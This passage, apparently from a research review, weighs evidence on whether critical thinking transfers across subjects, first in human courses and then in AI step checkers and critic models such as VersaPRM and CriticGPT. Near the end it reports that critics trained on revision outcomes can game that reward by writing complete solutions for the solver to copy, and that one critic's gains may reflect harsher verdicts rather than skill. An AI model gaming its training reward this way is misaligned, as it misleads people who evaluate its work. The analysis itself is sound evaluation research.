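The largest body of evidence comes from two meta-analyses by Philip Abrami and colleagues. In 2008, they combined 117 studies with 20,698 participants and found an average effect size of 0.34. By 2015, they had collected 867 effects, from which they removed extreme results, studies without a comparison group and results from non-standardised tests. The remaining 341 effects averaged 0.30, enough to move an average student past about 62% of the comparison group. Eighty of the 341 were below zero. Chance will account for some of those, but many courses evidently have little effect.

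Abrami and colleagues also used Ennis's categories to compare four kinds of course. Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical Thinking as an Instructional Goal* (2023) reports their 2015 results.

| Type of course | What it teaches | Average effect | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Principles of critical thinking, without a particular subject | 0.26 | 44 |
| Infusion | A subject, with the principles made explicit | 0.29 | 152 |
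| Immersion | A subject, taught in a thought-provoking way without stating the principles | 0.23 | 61 |
| Mixed | General principles as a separate strand alongside a subject | 0.38 | 84 |

The differences between the four types of course were not statistically significant. In 2008, mixed courses had clearly done best and immersion courses worst, but the larger and stricter analysis did not confirm that ranking. The results are difficult to reconcile with a strict version of McPeck's view, which implies that general courses achieve nothing, or with the view that students must hear the principles stated, because immersion courses did nearly as well. But different researchers taught different students, so the averages are a poor guide to which method is best.

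Random assignment allows a fairer comparison. *Instructional effects on critical thinking* reports a small experiment in which researchers randomly assigned pairs of undergraduates to general, infusion or immersion teaching or to a control group.

Each pair then worked on an issue with no agreed solution. In *Instructional effects on critical thinking* (2008), only the infusion and immersion groups did significantly better than the control group, as McPeck would have predicted. But they did not do significantly better than the general group, and with at most 18 pairs per group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

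A study by Solon, which Davies describes in his 2006 paper, by contrast favors a general critical-thinking course. One class took such a course, with 40 hours of lessons and over 80 hours of homework. A psychology class had 10 hours of critical-thinking lessons, and a rhetoric class had none. Their final averages on one of the Cornell tests were 30.3, 26.9 and 23.3. But the students in the general course also had by far the most practice, and the study compared existing classes. Davies gives starting averages of about 44 for all three classes, which probably come from a different test, since otherwise all three got much worse.

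Some of the largest gains come from argument mapping, in which students draw an argument as a diagram with the conclusion at the top and the reasons and objections in linked boxes below. A map of Giuliani's claim would have "American health care is better" in the top box and the two survival rates underneath. The student then has to add the other assumptions needed to get from the rates to the conclusion, including that doctors in both countries find the cancer at the same stage. Drawing the map doesn't give the student the medical knowledge needed to doubt this assumption.

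Davies reports that first-year students at the University of Melbourne improved by 0.83 standard deviations during a 12-week mapping course. That gain is very large, but it comes from testing the same students before and after the course, so some of it could be due to taking the test twice or starting university. In Abrami and colleagues' data, studies without a comparison group averaged 0.39 and true experiments 0.30, so the weaker design probably explains only part of the Melbourne result.

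Individual attention may matter as well. Courses that combined discussion, realistic problems and one-to-one mentoring had an average effect of 0.57, compared with 0.32 for courses with only discussion and realistic problems. The higher figure is an average of only 19 effects, but the difference is plausible because a mentor can tell a student that a particular objection is mistaken, which a lecture on fallacies cannot do.

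### How closely the tests resemble the teaching

An average effect of 0.30 shows that students get better at critical-thinking tests, but it doesn't measure how far the skill transfers. Willingham writes that evaluations of these programmes seldom test transfer well, because they tend to use the same sort of task as the training. He supports this with three examples, not a count of evaluations. He reports that when researchers did test transfer, they found either no benefit or a modest one that faded quickly.

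Even the standardised tests can closely resemble what the courses teach. The Watson-Glaser test, one of the most widely used, covers skills such as recognising assumptions and judging inferences, which general courses also teach. A student whose score improves may have transferred the skill to new passages but not to a new kind of task. Kuncel adds that researchers often design the training around the test, which makes it hard to tell whether students have become better thinkers or are just better prepared for the test.

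Abrami and colleagues' results suggest that a close match between test and course does raise scores. When the test covered critical thinking in the subject of the course, the average effect was 0.57, nearly twice the figure for general tests. Excluding home-made tests and counting only standardised ones reduced it to 0.40, which removed more than half of the advantage over general tests. The remaining advantage is consistent with a skill that works best in the subject where students learned it, although the two averages come from different sets of studies.

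Willingham describes an experiment by Bensley and Spero (2014) in which psychology students learned to evaluate research, including how to tell a correlation from an experiment, while an active control group learned about memory. The first group became better at evaluating evidence in psychology, but the study tested students only on the subject they had practised.

The problem persists in newer research. Across 45 studies of university teaching published between 2010 and 2023, the tests often did not match the researchers' own definitions of critical thinking. Many of the studies also described the teaching in too little detail to show what caused any improvement.

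### One broad skill or many narrow ones

If critical thinking were a distinct general skill, scores on different tests of it should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on tests of something else. Kuncel combined the available correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Critical-thinking tests had an average correlation of 0.41 with each other and 0.48 with ordinary tests of cognitive ability, such as college admissions tests. By comparison, the reading and writing sections of one admissions test correlate at 0.71.

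So a student's score on one critical-thinking test predicts their general ability about as well as it predicts their score on another critical-thinking test. This partly supports McPeck, who doubted that the tests measured a special ability. But it also weakens his analogy with speed, because people who do well on one kind of reasoning test tend to do well on others. McPeck allowed for this by making a large exception for IQ.

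The correlations do not show that courses are useless. Kuncel notes that nursing knowledge also correlates with admissions scores, but being good at mathematics does not qualify someone to treat patients. Training can raise a specific skill without raising general ability. He therefore rejects the broad idea of critical thinking but accepts a limited set of narrow skills, such as using the law of large numbers and distinguishing correlation from causation. Checking that two groups started at the same stage would be a good addition to his list.

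A narrow skill helps with only a narrow range of problems. When Kuncel installed a staircase and lighting in his garage attic, none of his many decisions called for the law of large numbers. He similarly argues that the chemistry students who did not improve in the study by Lehman and colleagues had failed to learn a particular set of checks, rather than failed to learn to reason.

### Gains at college

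If years of practice in a subject produce better thinkers, college should help even without a special course. In *Does College Teach Critical Thinking?* (2016), Huber and Kuncel combined 71 research reports spanning 48 years and found that students' critical thinking improved substantially during a normal college experience. Efforts to promote critical thinking across a whole curriculum did not necessarily add to the long-term gains. Ordinary teaching may already provide much of the benefit, or students might have improved anyway as they grew older.

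Few studies can separate these explanations, because few follow people who don't go to college. Slate Star Codex's *College And Critical Thinking* (2015) describes one by Pascarella, who compared 30 college students with 17 similar people outside college. Both groups improved over a year, but the students gained 0.44 standard deviations more. With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.2 to 1.0, so the study is compatible with either no effect or a very large one.

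The level that students reach is also modest. *Higher education and critical thinking* (Conversable Economist, 2022) discusses an OECD report in which 58% of students entering higher education scored in the lowest two categories for critical thinking, compared with 47% of those about to leave. Students may have improved less than these figures suggest, because the share would also fall if weaker students dropped out.

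### Ability and disposition

Psychologists distinguish the ability to think critically from the disposition to do so, because people who can find a flaw don't always look for it. Kuncel calls the two "can do" and "will do". Someone with the ability but not the disposition would nod along to Giuliani's comparison on television, even though they could explain what is wrong with it if asked. Someone with only the disposition would distrust the figures but be unable to find the fault.

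Courses seem to improve both critical-thinking skills and dispositions. Abrami and colleagues found average effects of 0.30 on general skills and 0.23 on dispositions. The second figure is less trustworthy, because it comes from only 25 effects and because researchers usually measure dispositions by asking people about themselves. After a term of hearing that good thinkers are open-minded and demand evidence, students may describe themselves that way without behaving any differently. Still, the questionnaires measure something other than ability. In Kuncel's analysis, they correlated only 0.21 with tests of cognitive ability, less than half the figure for critical-thinking skills, but predicted students' grades almost as well.

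The disposition may also transfer more easily. Edward Glaser, who co-wrote the Watson-Glaser test, concluded in 1941 from an early experiment in teaching critical thinking that the attitude of wanting evidence for beliefs was the part most likely to transfer across subjects. He thought skill in applying logical methods depended on knowledge of the subject. This is close to Willingham's view that students can learn what they should do before they can do it.

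A reviewer who becomes more inclined to question survival figures will catch more false comparisons. But without knowing how each scheme enrols its shops, the reviewer will also object to fair ones. Abrami and colleagues used total test scores, which do not show how often students rejected sound arguments.

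## Mathematical step checkers applied to law, history and philosophy

People who take a critical-thinking course bring years of other experience to the test. Researchers have more control over language models, because they can train a model to find errors in mathematics and then use it, unchanged, to check answers in law or history. Most of this research uses process reward models, which score each step of a written solution for correctness. These models do less than a full critic because they give scores without reasons, but a low score shows where something may be wrong.

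### How a step checker works

Suppose a model makes five attempts to count the solutions of x² = 5x. In three, it divides both sides by x, finds x = 5 and answers "one". In the other two, it factorises, finds 0 and 5, and answers "two". A majority vote picks the wrong answer, but a process reward model can change the result.

1. A program splits each attempt into steps, usually at the blank lines.
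2. The process reward model reads the question and the attempt, and gives each step a score between 0 (wrong) and 1 (right).
3. The lowest step score becomes the score of the whole attempt, because one bad step can ruin an argument.
4. The program adds up the scores of all attempts that reach the same answer, and the answer with the highest total wins. This is called weighted majority voting.

If an attempt S has k steps with scores p₁ to pₖ, the two formulas are:

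score(S) = min(p₁, p₂, …, pₖ)

total for answer a = sum of score(S) over all attempts S that end in a

| Attempt | Answer | Step scores | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One | 0.9, 0.2, 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 2 | One | 0.9, 0.3, 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 3 | One | 0.8, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 4 | Two | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 5 | Two | 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.7 |

"One" wins the plain vote by three to two, but "two" wins the weighted vote by 1.5 to 0.8, because the checker gave low scores to the division by x. If the checker gave every attempt the same score, the weighted vote would have the same winner as the plain vote. The gain over plain voting therefore shows how well the checker separates good attempts from bad ones.

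The checker learns from solutions whose steps already have labels. People labelled the steps in PRM800K, a widely used set of mathematical solutions. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper method, in which a model continues the solution several times from a given step. The step's label depends on how often the model reaches the known answer, so this method works only for problems with an answer key.

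### Fourteen subjects

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (*VersaPRM*, 2025) tested mathematical checkers on 14 subjects. They drew 150 questions per subject from MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions, and discarded 41 duplicates. A small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote the solutions, and the main comparison used 16 solutions per question.

The table shows how many percentage points Qwen2.5-Math-PRM gained over plain majority voting. Of the mathematical checkers that Zeng and colleagues tested, this one gained the most in mathematics. The last column shows the gains for VersaPRM, a checker they trained on all 14 subjects.

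| Subject | Correct with plain voting | Gain with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Share of its mathematics gain | Gain with VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.40% | +4.80 | 100% | +6.47 |
| Physics | 58.53% | +2.94 | 61% | +6.34 |
| Chemistry | 58.67% | +2.00 | 42% | +7.46 |
| Psychology | 61.60% | +0.67 | 14% | +2.93 |
| Law | 35.93% | +0.35 | 7% | +7.93 |
| Philosophy | 44.83% | +0.34 | 7% | +4.30 |
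| History | 49.20% | +0.20 | 4% | +1.47 |

The mathematical checker kept about half of its benefit in physics and chemistry and almost none in law, philosophy or history. Thorndike's theory of shared elements predicts roughly this pattern, since physics and chemistry questions often involve calculation. Across the nine subjects that Zeng and colleagues considered distant from mathematics, the average gain was 0.40 points. Business, one of the nine, gained 1.68 points, while computer science, which they counted as close to mathematics, gained only 0.33. The amount of calculation in the questions may matter more than the name of the subject.

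An earlier study, *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024), had a similar result. It found that automatic step labels made better training data than whole-answer labels for the target task, but that the benefit did not generalise well to other tasks.

The abstract of *VersaPRM* reports gains in law of 7.9 points for VersaPRM and 1.3 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. The first figure matches the table, but the table lists a gain of 0.35 points for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. Math-Shepherd, another mathematical checker, gained 1.31 points, so the abstract probably attached that number to the wrong model.

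### What the small gains can tell us

Each subject has 150 questions, so one question is worth 0.67 percentage points. The psychology gain is therefore a single question, and the gains in law, philosophy and history are each about half a question or less. These gains are too small to rank the four subjects. Fractions of a question are possible because the published scores appear to be averages over several draws of 16 solutions.

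Even the larger gains are uncertain. Suppose a checker with no skill changes whether the answer is right on ten of the 150 questions. The changes would cancel out on average, but chance would typically leave a net gain or loss of about three questions, or two percentage points. So the table doesn't establish that the checker helps more in mathematics than in physics. The difference between the gains of 4.80 points in mathematics and 0.40 across the nine distant subjects is more reliable, because those subjects together have about 1,300 questions.

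The shares in the table also depend on the choice of checker. LlamaPRM800K, which Zeng and colleagues trained on the PRM800K labels, gained 3.00 points in mathematics and 0.86 in the distant subjects. That is a share of 29%, compared with 8% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. Math-Shepherd gained more in physics (3.34 points) than in mathematics (1.73). Still, none of the five mathematical checkers gained a full point across the distant subjects.

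A checker can only help if at least one of the 16 solutions reaches the right answer, and the small model may have known too little law to produce one often. That is unlikely to fully explain Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's small gain in law, because VersaPRM gained 7.93 points there on the same test. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM achieved 74% of VersaPRM's gain in mathematics but only 4% in law. History is less clear, because VersaPRM gained only 1.47 points, so there may have been little for any checker to improve.

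The multiple-choice format also limits the conclusions. Every question in the test has a correct option, even in law, so a checker can do well by recognising it without finding the faulty step in any wrong solution. A memo about whether a supplier knew of a deadline has no list of options. A high score on this test would therefore be weak evidence of critique skill in law.

A low score is also ambiguous, because it could reflect a lack of legal knowledge rather than an inability to check arguments. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM was built on a model specialised in mathematics. Zeng and colleagues found that a checker built on that model learned less from multi-subject training than one built on a general model, which they attributed to the specialised model's limited general knowledge. Willingham's view that people need to know a subject before they can follow good advice about reasoning in it seems to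 apply to models of this size too.

### Training on many subjects, with the answer key

Zeng and colleagues got much better results by training on the other subjects as well. They took 5,750 new questions from the 14 subjects and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 solutions to each. They then used a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, to look for the first bad step in each of the 84,098 solutions that passed some basic filters. They trained LlamaPRM800K further on the resulting labels and called the new model VersaPRM. Its average gain in the nine distant subjects was 3.31 points, up from 0.86.

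Some of this improvement could have come from getting used to MMLU-Pro questions. To test this, Zeng and colleagues trained one checker only on the mathematics part of the new data and another on a random sample of the same size from all subjects. The checker trained on the mixed sample did better in mathematics and in the other subjects, although both had practised on the same kind of question. The mathematics-only checker worked much like an active control group.

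The result shows that training on a variety of subjects helps, but it is not evidence that checking skill transfers from mathematics to law, because VersaPRM's training included law. Mixing subjects also does not always help. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports that RLVR training on several domains at once severely reduced a model's ability to verify individual steps.

The labels depended on the larger model's instructions, which defined good, acceptable and bad steps and gave the correct answer to each question. A reviewer of open-ended work wouldn't have an answer key. For each of 30 questions, Zeng and colleagues checked by hand one solution the model had labelled correct and two it had labelled flawed. They agreed with 83% of the "correct" labels and 70% of the "flawed" ones. When they removed both the definitions and the answer key, agreement fell to 7% and 62%, respectively.

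They removed both at once, so the test can't show how much of the collapse was due to the missing key. But the 7% does show that the labeller was reporting errors in sound solutions. Agreement of 83% on 30 solutions means that the researchers considered 25 of them sound. If they repeated the test on the same 30, agreement of 7% means that the labeller gave the right verdict on only two, so it must have reported errors in at least 23 of the 25 sound solutions.

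A model reviewing a legal memo has no answer key to work from. Better definitions or a stronger model might prevent most of these false alarms, but the method that made VersaPRM useful in law relied on law questions with known answers, so it cannot be extended directly to memos, policy papers or essays.

Even with this help, checkers often fail to find the exact error, a weakness that a gain in weighted voting can easily hide. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) used the same kind of multi-subject data and tested whether checkers could locate the first wrong step. A checker trained on step labels scored 49.45 out of 100 on F1, which here combines success on flawed solutions with success on sound ones. A checker that learned only whether each whole solution contained an error scored 46.01, so step labels added little.

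### Does each step follow from the last?

Another approach is to change what the checker learns. A step can be wrong because it misstates a fact or because it doesn't follow from the previous step. Facts differ from subject to subject, but a gap in reasoning might look much the same in law and mathematics.

*ContextPRM* (2025) builds on this idea, using the same solutions as VersaPRM and also starting from LlamaPRM800K. But its checker is given only the question, the previous step and the current step, rather than the whole solution so far. A language model relabelled the data using criteria that included contradictions, irrelevance and conclusions that don't follow. Using these stricter criteria, it found errors in 25% of the solutions previously labelled correct.

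In the nine distant subjects, the new checker gained 6.5 points over plain voting, while VersaPRM gained 2.2. In mathematics, the new checker did 2.2% worse than VersaPRM. In the distant subjects, the new labels alone improved on VersaPRM by only 0.84 points and the new training method alone by only 1.07, but together they improved on it by 4.3. *ContextPRM* says this is because the labels and the training have to match, which is reasonable, but such a large interaction needs replicating.

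The most relevant experiment trained separate checkers on one subject each. The psychology checker gained 3.6 points on average across the test subjects and the philosophy checker gained 3.4, while VersaPRM, which was trained on all 14 subjects, gained 2.7. The health checker gained 2.9 points, the physics checker 1.7 and the history checker 1.2. Training on a few hundred philosophy questions was apparently enough to improve checking in several other subjects.

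This is encouraging evidence of transfer, but every one of these checkers had already trained on mathematical steps, so none had learned to check from philosophy alone. *ContextPRM* suggests that philosophy, psychology and health did well because they depend on logic, while history and physics depend on knowledge. Classing health as more logical than physics is odd, and the classification seems to have been made after the scores were known. *ContextPRM* also suggests a simpler explanation, that a mathematical checker learned more from the less mathematical subjects because they were newer to it.

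One published example also suggests that the checker learned about more than the flow of an argument. In a solution to a question about how the body breaks down fat, one step says that the process needs biotin, when the right answer is riboflavin. ContextPRM gave this step a score of 0.01, while VersaPRM gave it 0.98. The step fits with the one before it, so ContextPRM must have used some knowledge of biochemistry, or at least something other than coherence.

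Checking each step only against its neighbours can also miss problems in long documents. The policy paper on free buses mentioned the new ring road three pages before it credited free fares with the fall in traffic. A checker given only the previous step could not connect the two.

### Judging steps or whole answers

In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) questioned whether step-by-step checking is the right method outside mathematics. They compared four types of checker, which judge either each step or the whole solution at once, and either output a score directly or write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. In each comparison, all four started from the same base model.

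| Checker | Results in mathematics | Results across 14 subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Direct score for the whole solution | Weakest | About the same as direct step scores |
| Direct score for each step | Better than a direct score for the whole | About the same as direct whole-solution scores |
| Written reasoning about each step | Close to the best | Weakest |
| Written reasoning about the whole solution | Best by a small margin | Best |

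The checker that wrote about the whole solution also did best on a set of graduate-level science questions. On medical and legal exams, it beat the written step checker on solutions by one model and roughly tied with it on solutions by another. A method that comes close to first on mathematical tests can come last elsewhere, which matters to anyone choosing a checker based on those tests. However, the whole-solution checker takes about a hundred times as long per solution as a direct score.

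One reason for the reversal is the length of the solutions. If a checker wrongly flags 2% of sound steps, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag about 10% of sound five-step solutions and 45% of sound thirty-step solutions. Lee and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain assumptions about how its mistakes are related, a step checker's error grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. Label quality also matters, since the direct step checker got much worse when Lee and colleagues deliberately corrupted some of the step labels in mathematical data.

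The other reason matters less for critique. About 15% of the mathematical solutions that Lee and colleagues examined contained an error but still reached the right answer, often because the writer noticed the mistake and recovered. A step checker gives such a solution a low score, which counts against the checker in a test of final answers. But a person who asks for criticism may well want to hear about an error even if it did not change the conclusion. The whole-solution checker's advantage in choosing answers therefore may not carry over to criticising them.

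Lee and colleagues also compared training on all 14 subjects with training only on the subject of the test. The direct checkers did much worse when trained on a single subject. Training on other subjects had probably helped them, although the single-subject checkers also had far less data. The checkers that wrote out their reasoning lost little and sometimes improved. They may have needed less training because they could make better use of the base model's existing knowledge.

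### From logic to language, and from medicine to mathematics

Kamoi and colleagues trained checkers only on formal logic and formal proofs of answers to mathematical word problems, where software can verify each step exactly. They then used the checkers to choose the best of seven solutions to problems in ordinary English.

With a Llama base model, training on formal logic raised accuracy from 69.2% to 81.2% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and from 90.4% to 97.2% on puzzles about when somebody could have been free. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro questions without mathematics fell from 56.8% to 54.8%, a difference well within chance. With a Qwen base model, most changes were small. The training therefore helped one model judge everyday inferences, but did not clearly help either model with academic subjects. Cheng and colleagues found less benefit from teaching people a logic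 course, but they used the selection task, which is much harder than these problems.

The training may also have made the checker too strict. In one solution to a mathematics problem, a step rounded 5.444… to 5.44, which did not harm the answer. The original model scored the step 1.00, and the trained checker scored it 0.68. Such rounding would be an error in a formal proof but not in most other writing.

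*MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison between two subjects because, unlike weighted voting, it directly measures whether a checker finds the faulty steps. Zheng and colleagues put errors such as invented test results or missing safety checks into solutions to 6,500 medical questions, and had 86 physicians review the training and test material. The best mathematical checker that worked properly on the test found 31.7% of the faulty steps. A checker that Zheng and colleagues trained on medical solutions found 75.7%, and raised a false alarm on only 2% of the solutions without errors.

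Transfer in the other direction was much better. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in mathematical solutions, the medical checker scored 55.3 out of 100, although all the step labels in its training were medical. Its base model, Qwen3-8B, scored 10.8. The medical checker did better than six of the nine mathematical checkers in the comparison, though the best of the nine scored 73.1.

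The rise from 10.8 to 55.3 could partly reflect the model learning the required answer format or when to raise an objection. To test this on a second set of mathematical problems, Zheng and colleagues adjusted the untrained model until it accepted about 98% of correct steps, as the medical checker did. The medical checker found only 24.7% of the errors, but the untrained model found at most 8.5%, so the training had improved the model's ability to tell good steps from bad ones.

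Qwen3-8B probably knew a lot of mathematics already, and the medical training seems to have taught it to use this knowledge for checking. The mathematical checkers came from other base models, which may have known too little medicine to do the same. This explanation is more likely than medicine teaching a more general kind of checking than mathematics does. The choice of base model clearly matters, because a Llama model with the same medical training did slightly better than Qwen3-8B on the medical test but scored only 25.2 on ProcessBench.

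The medical checker found 97.5% of steps with altered numbers, but only 53.4% of the errors created by deleting a step that the argument needed. The supplier memo has this kind of gap, because nothing in it shows that anyone mentioned the deadline.

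## Critics trained on code and mathematics

Several groups have gone beyond step checkers and trained models to write explanations of errors, mostly in code or mathematics, where they can check the results. Many report benefits outside the training domain. Most of these benefits are in solving problems, though, and a model can improve at that without getting better at finding errors in finished work.

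### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

The best-known early critic is CriticGPT, which OpenAI made from a GPT-4 model that is now several generations old. OpenAI trained ChatGPT on human ratings of its answers and wanted a model that would show the raters errors they might overlook. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, focused on Python code and trained the critic in four steps.

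1. Contractors took code that ChatGPT had written and inserted subtle bugs. For each bug, they wrote the comment that a reviewer who had caught it would leave. They also tried to make sure that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts.
2. The same contractors compared three model-written critiques of the altered code with their own comments. They rated whether each critique found the inserted bug, missed anything else serious, complained about trivia or invented problems, and how good it was overall.
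3. A reward model learned to predict the overall rankings.
4. Reinforcement learning then pushed the critic towards critiques that the reward model scored highly.

In one published example, a function was supposed to open only files in a folder called /safedir. It checked whether the file's path started with "/safedir", which would also allow files in /safedir_old. In its critique, CriticGPT quoted the line, explained that someone could get around the check with a similarly named folder, and suggested a safer check.

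Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse than those trained on code with inserted bugs. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, but they agreed more when they knew about a specific bug that a good critique should mention. As in Klahr and Carver's debugging lessons, somebody knew where the fault was, so the learner could get reliable feedback. An editor could also insert a bad inference into a legal memo, and McAleese and colleagues chose the method partly because they hoped it would work for open-ended tasks.

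### Bugs caught and bugs invented

For errors that ChatGPT had made by itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons, and to those of ChatGPT, which had no special training as a critic, equally often. CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, although the reviewers typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. McAleese and colleagues estimate that a model without the critique training would have needed about 30 times as much initial training to catch as many inserted bugs, but they call this a naive extrapolation.

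CriticGPT also invented problems much more often than people did. In the /safedir example, it exaggerated the seriousness of some other issues. Critiques that made more claims caught more bugs but also contained more false alarms, so McAleese and colleagues added a search procedure that lets the user choose a balance. It generates 28 critiques and picks the one with the highest value of:

reward model's score + length bonus × number of passages criticised

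Suppose one critique scores 2.0 and criticises two passages, while another scores 1.4 and criticises five. A length bonus of 0.1 per passage brings the totals to 2.2 and 1.9, so the shorter critique ranks higher. Raising the bonus to 0.3 brings them to 2.6 and 2.9, so the longer one ranks higher. Changing the bonus therefore changes the critic's response criterion, or how readily it criticises, without further training.

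The training did more than shift this balance. McAleese and colleagues trained a version of ChatGPT for about as long as CriticGPT but on ordinary chat data, which makes it a good active control. CriticGPT caught more of ChatGPT's naturally occurring bugs than this version did, and a larger share of its claims were true. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone and invented fewer problems than CriticGPT alone.

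Even within Python, however, the skill was partly tied to the training examples, as Thorndike's shared-elements account predicts. Relative to the standard ChatGPT, CriticGPT without the search procedure did better on inserted bugs than on natural ones. It had learned not to report many kinds of error that contractors rarely inserted.

Difficulty was another limit. McAleese and colleagues collected pairs of solutions to hard programming contest problems, one that passed all the tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running the code, and critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly help them. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve these problems, while the critic had only one attempt at each critique, so more attempts might have helped. Still, training in a domain evidently doesn't enable a critic to find every error there.

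### Answers that a first reader had called flawless

McAleese and colleagues also tried CriticGPT on a large set of ChatGPT answers, most of which were not about code. A contractor had rated each one flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate test without critiques, a second person gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the answers that a first person had called flawless.

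CriticGPT found hundreds of errors in this way. Although it had practised critiquing only code, it could clearly write useful critiques of other material too. But these results do not establish that practising on code made it any better at doing so.

To find out, McAleese and colleagues would have had to run a model without critique training on the same answers. They made this comparison for code, using ChatGPT, but not for the mostly non-code answers. A GPT-4 model has already been trained on a lot of text about history, cooking and medicine, so ChatGPT might also have reached 24%. It might even have done better, because CriticGPT had learned to ignore some kinds of error.

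The training also went beyond code. The reward model learned from all the critique comparisons and from as much general ChatGPT data as the computing budget allowed, so some of what it rewarded in a critique may have come from people's ratings of ordinary conversations.

The gap between 24% and 6% is also hard to interpret because only one group of reviewers saw critiques. A critique can point a reviewer to a real flaw they would have missed, but it can also persuade them that a harmless sentence is a serious flaw. McAleese and colleagues warn that invented bugs can mislead people. Having other reviewers rate the same flagged answers without the critiques would have shown more clearly how much of the gap came from CriticGPT picking out worse answers.

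Finally, people reviewed only the answers that CriticGPT flagged, so the share of flawed answers it found is unknown. Suppose 60 of 1,000 answers are seriously flawed. If the critic flags 100 answers and 24 of them are flawed, it has found 40% of the flawed answers. If it flags 25 and six are flawed, it has found only 10%. In both cases, reviewers would confirm 24% of its flags.

### Rewarding verdicts and revisions

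More recent critics often learn from the results of their critiques. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) used one model to solve mathematics problems and a second to criticise its solutions, which the first model then revised. They trained only the critic, and the simplest reward was whether the revised answer was correct.

That reward made the critic too lenient. It rarely led the solver to abandon a right answer, but it didn't get much better at correcting wrong ones. Xi and colleagues then tried giving the full reward for turning a wrong answer into a right one and only a fifth of it for keeping a right answer right. This made the critic too harsh, and the solver became more likely to abandon right answers. Each reward made the critic better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other. The researchers solved this by training the critic first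 on its verdicts alone, then rewarding successful revisions as well as correct verdicts.

The critic worked well on problems like those used in its training. A small solver answered 36.9% of problems in the MATH test correctly on its own and 48.6% after revision. The critic's verdicts were right 82.8% of the time, compared with 66.5% for a critic that had learned only from example critiques.

The tests that Xi and colleagues call out-of-domain still use problems with checkable answers. SVAMP consists of simple arithmetic word problems, so it tests near transfer. TheoremQA tests somewhat farther transfer because its questions come from mathematics, physics, engineering and finance. With the larger of two critics, the solver's accuracy rose from 80.3% to 89.7% on SVAMP but only from 19.4% to 21.4% on TheoremQA.

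In further experiments with stronger solvers, the critic's verdicts on TheoremQA seemed to improve greatly. The table compares them with accepting every answer and rejecting every answer, two strategies that require no skill.

| Solver and test | Accept everything | Reject everything | Critic trained on examples | Critique-RL critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 84.6% | 15.4% | 83.4% | 93.0% |
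| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, TheoremQA | 21.6% | 78.4% | 24.4% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 79.1% | 20.9% | 80.2% | 89.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, TheoremQA | 21.4% | 78.6% | 23.0% | 46.6% |

On MATH-500, the Critique-RL critic did better than either strategy, so it must have been able to tell right answers from wrong ones. On TheoremQA, its accuracy was about 50%, roughly twice that of the critic trained on examples but well below what it would have achieved by rejecting everything. Rejecting half the answers at random would also have given an accuracy of about 50%. The critic may only have become more willing to say "wrong", and the overall figures can't rule this out. Xi and colleagues overstate the result when they present these figures as evidence of strong generalisation.

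A critic rewarded for successful revisions can also earn that reward by solving the problem itself instead of critiquing the answer. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) trained a critic to advise another model on multi-step tasks. The training used MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, and the other model's success rate there rose by 25 percentage points. The critic also helped on two other sets of tasks without further training. But when a task could be solved in one pass, the critic could learn to write a complete solution for the other model to copy.

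Copying is common even without that training. In *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026), a critic gave detailed advice to a model repairing software. In 23 of 50 cases, more than 30% of the lines in the submitted code came directly from the critic. A higher success rate after critique may therefore be due to copying, which can't be determined without reading the critiques.

### Practice at judging code and skill at logic puzzles

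Other studies test whether training in critique helps a model solve problems itself. Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *CRITIQUE-CODER*, trained models to write programs but replaced 20% of the exercises with critique tasks. In these, the model read a problem and a finished program, wrote a critique, and received a reward if its final verdict of "true" or "false" was right. A program counted as correct if it passed more than 80% of its tests, so the model would sometimes have earned a reward for approving a buggy program.

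On four kinds of logic puzzle, the original version of the smaller model averaged 46.7%, a version trained only on writing programs averaged 48.8%, and a version trained on both writing and critiquing programs averaged 52.8%. The version trained only on writing is a good active control because it had the same data and training apart from the critique exercises. Practice at judging code therefore probably improved performance on puzzles that contain no code. This is fairly far transfer in subject matter, but the model was solving puzzles with known answers, not criticising solutions.

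In a further experiment, Ruan and colleagues had the trained model write ten programs for each problem and judge each one 64 times. They submitted the program with the most favourable verdicts, but this brought no improvement. The model could not pick out its own best programs, even though it had practised giving this kind of verdict on code.

Ruan and colleagues suggest that critique training helps a model check its reasoning as it works, and that a finished program gives it too little information to judge by. That would explain both results, although they did not test this directly. The programs in the model's training also came from another model, which may have made its own programs harder to judge. In any case, better puzzle scores are poor evidence that a model will critique its own work well.

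### Exchanging critiques between mathematics and science

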